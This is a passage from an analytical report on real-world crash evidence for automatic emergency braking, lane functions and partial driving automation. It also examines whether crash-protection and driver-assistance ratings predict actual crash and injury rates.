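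A carmaker that can switch functions on remotely could combine the strengths of both methods by giving a free trial to randomly chosen owners and comparing all their crashes, with the system on or off, with those of owners who did not get it. Random choice would make the two groups alike in cars, roads and caution. If the trial cut owners' major collisions by 20 percent overall from Tesla's rate of one per 2.2 million manual miles, a comparison with about 51,000 cars in each group, each driven 12,000 miles, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction within a year.

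## What crash data show about assistance systems and ratings

In crash records, cars with AEB clearly crash less often than similar cars without it, but nobody has shown a benefit from partial automation. There is good evidence that cars with better crash-protection ratings do better on the road than cars with worse ones, but little evidence that the same is true of driver-assistance ratings.

### Emergency braking

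The largest body of US evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE to analyse. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles. Nine carmakers, which together account for over 80 percent of US sales, listed the functions each vehicle had when it left the factory. Tesla is not a member of PARTS. MITRE matched the vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of them had been in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

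PARTS had no mileage data for these vehicles, so it measured exposure by counting how often other vehicles rear-ended them. That count should depend on how much the vehicles are driven and in what traffic, but not on their own AEB.

| Vehicles | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle ran into them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

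Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42, an unadjusted reduction of 58 percent in these crashes with AEB. Cars with AEB are also newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age and sex, weather, light and other factors, PARTS estimates the reduction at 49 percent, plus or minus one point. Every vehicle with AEB also had FCW, so this figure covers the two together.

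This method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more drivers to hit cars with AEB from behind. Cicchino avoided that problem by using odometer readings and also found a 49 percent reduction for Nissan Rogues with FCW and AEB on motorways. Her margin of error is much wider, from 29 to 64 percent. Nissan supplied no data to the 2025 PARTS studies, so the two results come from different cars as well as different methods.

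PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applies the first study's method to injury crashes. The table combines the two studies, and its raw figures come from the counts in the first.

| Function | Crashes it should prevent | Raw reduction, all crashes | Adjusted, all crashes | Adjusted, moderate or worse injury | Adjusted, serious or fatal injury |
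|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with FCW | Running into the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 26% | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road | 8% | 2%, not significant | 5%, not significant | Not significant |
| The same plus lane keeping assistance | Leaving the road | 32% | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| The same plus lane centering | Leaving the road | 40% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

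For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.

The adjustment removes about a sixth of the apparent effect of AEB, but nine-tenths of the effect of the fullest set of lane functions. A modest error in the adjustment could therefore eliminate the lane effect but not the AEB effect. The adjustment is hardest for cars built since 2020, because few of them lack these functions. For those years, PARTS assumes that crash rates kept falling with each model year as they had earlier for unequipped cars.

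AEB cut crashes with minor injuries by 57 percent, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42 percent (range 36 to 47 percent). PARTS suggests that many of the worst crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB cannot always handle. It tried to analyse deaths alone, but there were too few for a stable result, so it plans to use the national database of fatal crashes. The data therefore show that AEB prevents many serious injuries, but not how many deaths it prevents.

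PARTS also found that AEB works less well in the dark, in bad weather, on wet roads, on curves and at intersections. Its effect is weaker when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, bus or large truck, though PARTS had data on few such crashes. The effect also falls by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds the car weighs. Most rating tests use a dummy car in daylight on a dry, straight track, where AEB works best.

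The effect of speed is less clear, because police reports record the speed limit, not how fast the car was going. AEB was least effective on roads with limits under 25 mph, and less effective than average where the limit was 25 to 34 mph. This does not show that AEB works well at 75 mph, because many rear-end crashes on fast roads probably happen in slowing traffic, and crashes like the one in San Antonio are too rare to noticeably change the average.

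Pedestrian AEB prevents a far smaller share of the crashes it targets than vehicle-to-vehicle AEB does. The estimated reduction is 9 percent, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 14 percent, and newer cars did not do significantly better than older ones. PARTS found no difference between day and night, but with only 4,168 crashes among equipped cars it could easily have missed one. PARTS also counted crashes involving people on bicycles and scooters, whom some of these systems may not detect.

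Insurance claims show the same pattern, at least for damage. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015–2023 Mazdas by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Cars with AEB alone had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without it. Cars with the fullest package, which included pedestrian AEB, ACC, lane departure prevention and rear AEB, had 39 percent fewer. Much of the extra benefit came from rear AEB, which prevents bumps in car parks. The package that added an alert for tired or distracted drivers did not reduce claims further, perhaps because the alert works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph.

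The average cost of a claim rose with most of these packages, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. IIHS adds that the functions mainly prevent slower crashes, so the remaining claims are costlier. Injury claims fell by 21 percent with the fullest package, but the decrease was not statistically significant. A 39 percent drop in property claims therefore does not mean that 39 percent fewer people were hurt.

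The University of Michigan's transport institute, UMTRI (2026), has extended this work to newer cars in its eighth study with General Motors, which covers about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. GM says the study confirms that these functions reduce crashes and injuries.

### Partial automation

The evidence looks quite different for ACC and lane centering. In 2021, HLDI compared insurance claims for cars with and without these systems, using data from insurers that cover 85 percent of US private passenger vehicles. IIHS (2024) reports the results for two groups of cars.

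| Cars | Functions | Claims for damage to others' property | Claims for damage to the driver's own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–2019 | FCW and AEB | 8% lower | Little change |
| | With ACC | No further reduction | Little change |
| | With ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centering | No further reduction | Little change |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–2017 | FCW and AEB | 13% lower | 7% lower |
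| | With ACC | 25% lower | No further reduction |
| | With Driving Assistant Plus, which adds lane centering | No further significant reduction | No further significant reduction |

All the percentages compare cars with these functions to cars without them. The larger reduction for BMWs with ACC may come from the better AEB that some of them had.

These results provide little evidence about motorway driving. Cicchino calculates that only 6 percent of US police-reported crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of the kinds that partial automation might prevent. Even if every driver used a perfect system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3 percent of all crashes. The maximum possible reduction in insurance claims is lower still, and claims data also could not have revealed a system that made motorway crashes somewhat more common.

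Her matched study of the same BMWs and Rogues looked at motorways separately, with slow roads as a check.

| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance function | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (0 to 45) | 43% fewer (20 to 59) |
| Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer (0 to 44) | 31% fewer (7 to 49) |
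| BMW, lane-departure crashes | 11% fewer (32 fewer to 17 more) | No significant difference |

The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist look about a quarter safer on motorways, but the difference was larger on slow roads. If ProPILOT Assist were the reason, the difference should be largest on motorways, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, since the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a better package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have it.

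(IIHS's announcement says that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 44 percent fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with no lane functions. The ratio in the study itself is 0.66, which is 34 percent fewer.)

The check on slow roads also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If people who bought ProPILOT Assist drove more of their miles on motorways, they would have more motorway crashes per total mile and fewer crashes elsewhere, even if the system prevented some crashes. That could produce the pattern she found. Her study therefore shows, as she presents it, that the apparent benefit is not convincing evidence that the system works, but it does not show that the system had no effect.

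Low use makes any effect harder to find, and even a system that worked could have an effect well inside the margins in the table. She cites a field study of Volvo's system in which drivers used it for 8 to 20 percent of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, with individuals ranging from 0.2 to 65 percent. Of owners of GM cars with Super Cruise, 28 percent never used it. The rest used it for an average of 40 percent of their miles on roads where it was available, though nearly half of them used it for less than 10 percent.

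Other studies mostly agree with hers. She reports that Leslie and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. She also reports that Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller advantage than Tesla had published.

The PARTS injury study has the best result so far for lane centering, but its data do not show that lane centering adds any benefit to lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance. Cars with all three functions had 12 percent fewer serious or fatal road-departure crashes than cars with none of them, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 21 percent. For moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 11 percent with all three functions and 9 percent without lane centering, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely.

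PARTS also found that the package with lane centering was least effective on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers would be expected to use it most. It calls this result unintuitive and does not explain it. One possibility is that its measure of exposure, which relies on rear-end crashes, is poorly suited to road-departure crashes. Cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads, while rear-end crashes happen mostly elsewhere.

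The systems in these studies are also old. IIHS points out that the BMWs and Nissans were five to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. Tesla's figures suggest a large benefit for its current system, but much of the difference could be because the system is used in easier driving conditions. So far there is no good evidence that partial automation prevents crashes or increases them overall.

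### Star ratings and injuries

Researchers have compared star ratings with real injuries since the 1990s, including in Kahane's study of head-on collisions in the United States. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied crashes between two cars in Sweden. They found that, for severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference for minor injuries and warned that the link may be weaker for individual models.

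Their method, called paired comparison, works because two cars that hit each other are in the same crash, so researchers do not need to know how severe it was. In simplified form, suppose a group of four-star cars collides with a group of two-star cars. In 40 crashes both drivers are hurt, in 20 only the driver of the four-star car, and in 40 only the driver of the two-star car. The injuries number 60 in the four-star cars and 80 in the others, so the relative risk is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. (Researchers also have to correct for weight, since the heavier car protects its occupants better.)

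The same feature prevents a paired comparison from measuring crash avoidance, however large the benefit of AEB. If AEB on the four-star cars prevented half of those crashes across the board, the injuries would fall to 30 and 40, but the relative risk would still be 0.75.

Swedish researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer cars and many more crashes. They found that the risk of death was about 40 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 16 points, and that the risk of permanent impairment was lower by a similar amount. The pattern has held up over two decades. However, *Cars that are good performers in tests also protect people*, a summary of one Swedish comparison, reports that researchers had doubts because most of the crashes were not frontal and police reports give little detail about hospital treatment.

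Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores also correlate with injury severity in real crashes. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, by Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, covers people hit by cars in Sweden between 2003 and 2010. Where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, pedestrians hit by cars with two stars for pedestrian protection had a 17 percent lower average risk of permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars. For more severe impairment, the risk was 38 percent lower. The study found no statistically significant benefit from brake assist, which adds force when a driver brakes hard in an emergency.

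This evidence all concerns what happens once a crash has begun, so it supports the Crash Protection stage of Euro NCAP's current scheme much better than it supports the overall stars, which also depend on the other three stages. A new car may get four stars because it monitors its driver poorly and still protect people in a crash as well as a five-star car.

### Ratings of assistance and crash rates

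PARTS has made the most direct check of whether assistance ratings predict crashes. It used the results that carmakers gave NHTSA for models from 2018 to 2023 to compare the effect of AEB in cars that passed and cars that failed two of the tests. One tested dynamic brake support, and the other tested crash imminent braking with a car travelling at 45 mph towards another moving at 20 mph.

In both cases, AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in models that failed than it did on average, which gives limited support to NHTSA's checkmarks. PARTS looked at each factor separately, so something else could explain part of the difference. For example, large pickups might fail more often and also benefit less from AEB because they are heavy.

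Models with no recorded result did better than the average in both comparisons. PARTS advises caution about this group because a missing result can mean the test was pending, the test was never run, or the records did not match. Both tests were NHTSA's older, easier ones, so these comparisons do not establish how well the new tests predict crashes.

PARTS does not publish results by carmaker or model. Its rules require at least three carmakers in each vehicle class so that nobody can identify any one of them. This probably helps persuade competitors to share data, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the cars that score best in tests also have the most effective AEB.

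None of these studies groups cars by Euro NCAP's Assisted Driving grade, Consumer Reports' ranking or the IIHS safeguard rating, so it remains unknown whether a system graded Very Good has fewer crashes than one graded Moderate.

Such a study would need records of when each system was on, by road and conditions. It would compare crash rates with the system on and off in the same cars on the same class of road, which largely removes differences between owners. It would then test whether systems with higher grades do better in that comparison. Researchers would have to match each grade to the software and market it covers, since Euro NCAP grades European cars and the largest crash data are American. They should also count crashes within 30 seconds of a handover, as the federal order does.

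To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference in major collision rates between two groups of systems, the study would need about 280 major collisions in the worse group. At Tesla's rate of one per 2.2 million manual miles, each group would have to drive roughly 600 million miles with the system on. That would take 200,000 cars per group, each driving 3,000 such miles in a year. The study would need more miles on motorways, where collisions are rarer.

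Carmakers already have much of the data. GM announced in April 2026 that its customers had driven one billion hands-free miles with Super Cruise. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* describes how LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data remotely from customers' GM cars, including 5,829 with Super Cruise from model year 2021. That is enough cars to study how people use the system and how often they brake hard, but far too few to compare crash rates.

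Researchers can already attempt to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, does so using federal reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles and police records of human drivers' crashes. The comparison was difficult even for these vehicles, because reporting rules differ and the researchers had to classify crashes from written accounts, which they do not expect to be practical as fleets grow.

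### The case that ratings make the fleet safer

Ratings can save lives even if they don't predict which of two models is safer. If a rating leads carmakers to fit a function that works, buyers benefit even if they have never heard of the rating.

A rough pass/fail mark may do more good than a finely graded score that few carmakers respond to. Suppose the pass/fail mark leads carmakers to put AEB on ten million cars that would otherwise lack it, and that one in 200 of those cars would run into the vehicle ahead each year without it. If AEB prevents half of these crashes, it would avoid 25,000 a year for as long as the cars are in use. These numbers are invented, except for the half.

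This argument is strongest for AEB, because its benefit is large and well established. PARTS also found that AEB prevented 46 percent of rear-end crashes in 2015–2017 models and 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. Ratings can explain only part of this improvement and of the spread of AEB, since carmakers were also keeping a voluntary commitment to fit it. Strandroth and colleagues similarly credit both regulation and consumer tests with making car fronts injure pedestrians less.

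Work vehicles offer a comparison with passenger cars, because IIHS began to rate them only in June 2026. In October, IIHS (2026) published their first crash-avoidance results and reported that marginal and poor ratings were common among cargo vans and heavy pickups, which lagged behind passenger cars. At least one vehicle did well in each test, so good performance was possible. The comparison is rough because work vehicles are also harder to stop, and many federal safety standards for passenger cars do not apply to them.

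Fitting a vehicle with automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not ensure that it works well. IIHS reports that Stellantis this year became the last carmaker to meet the voluntary commitment to fit AEB to heavier vehicles. Yet PARTS found no statistically significant reduction in rear-end crashes for heavy-duty pickups with AEB in earlier model years. Unlike a commitment that counts only whether a vehicle has AEB, a test that grades performance gives carmakers a reason to improve it.

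The same argument does not yet apply to partial automation, which has no demonstrated safety benefit to spread. Ratings of its safeguards could still reduce the risk by improving driver monitoring, but nobody has yet shown this with crash data.
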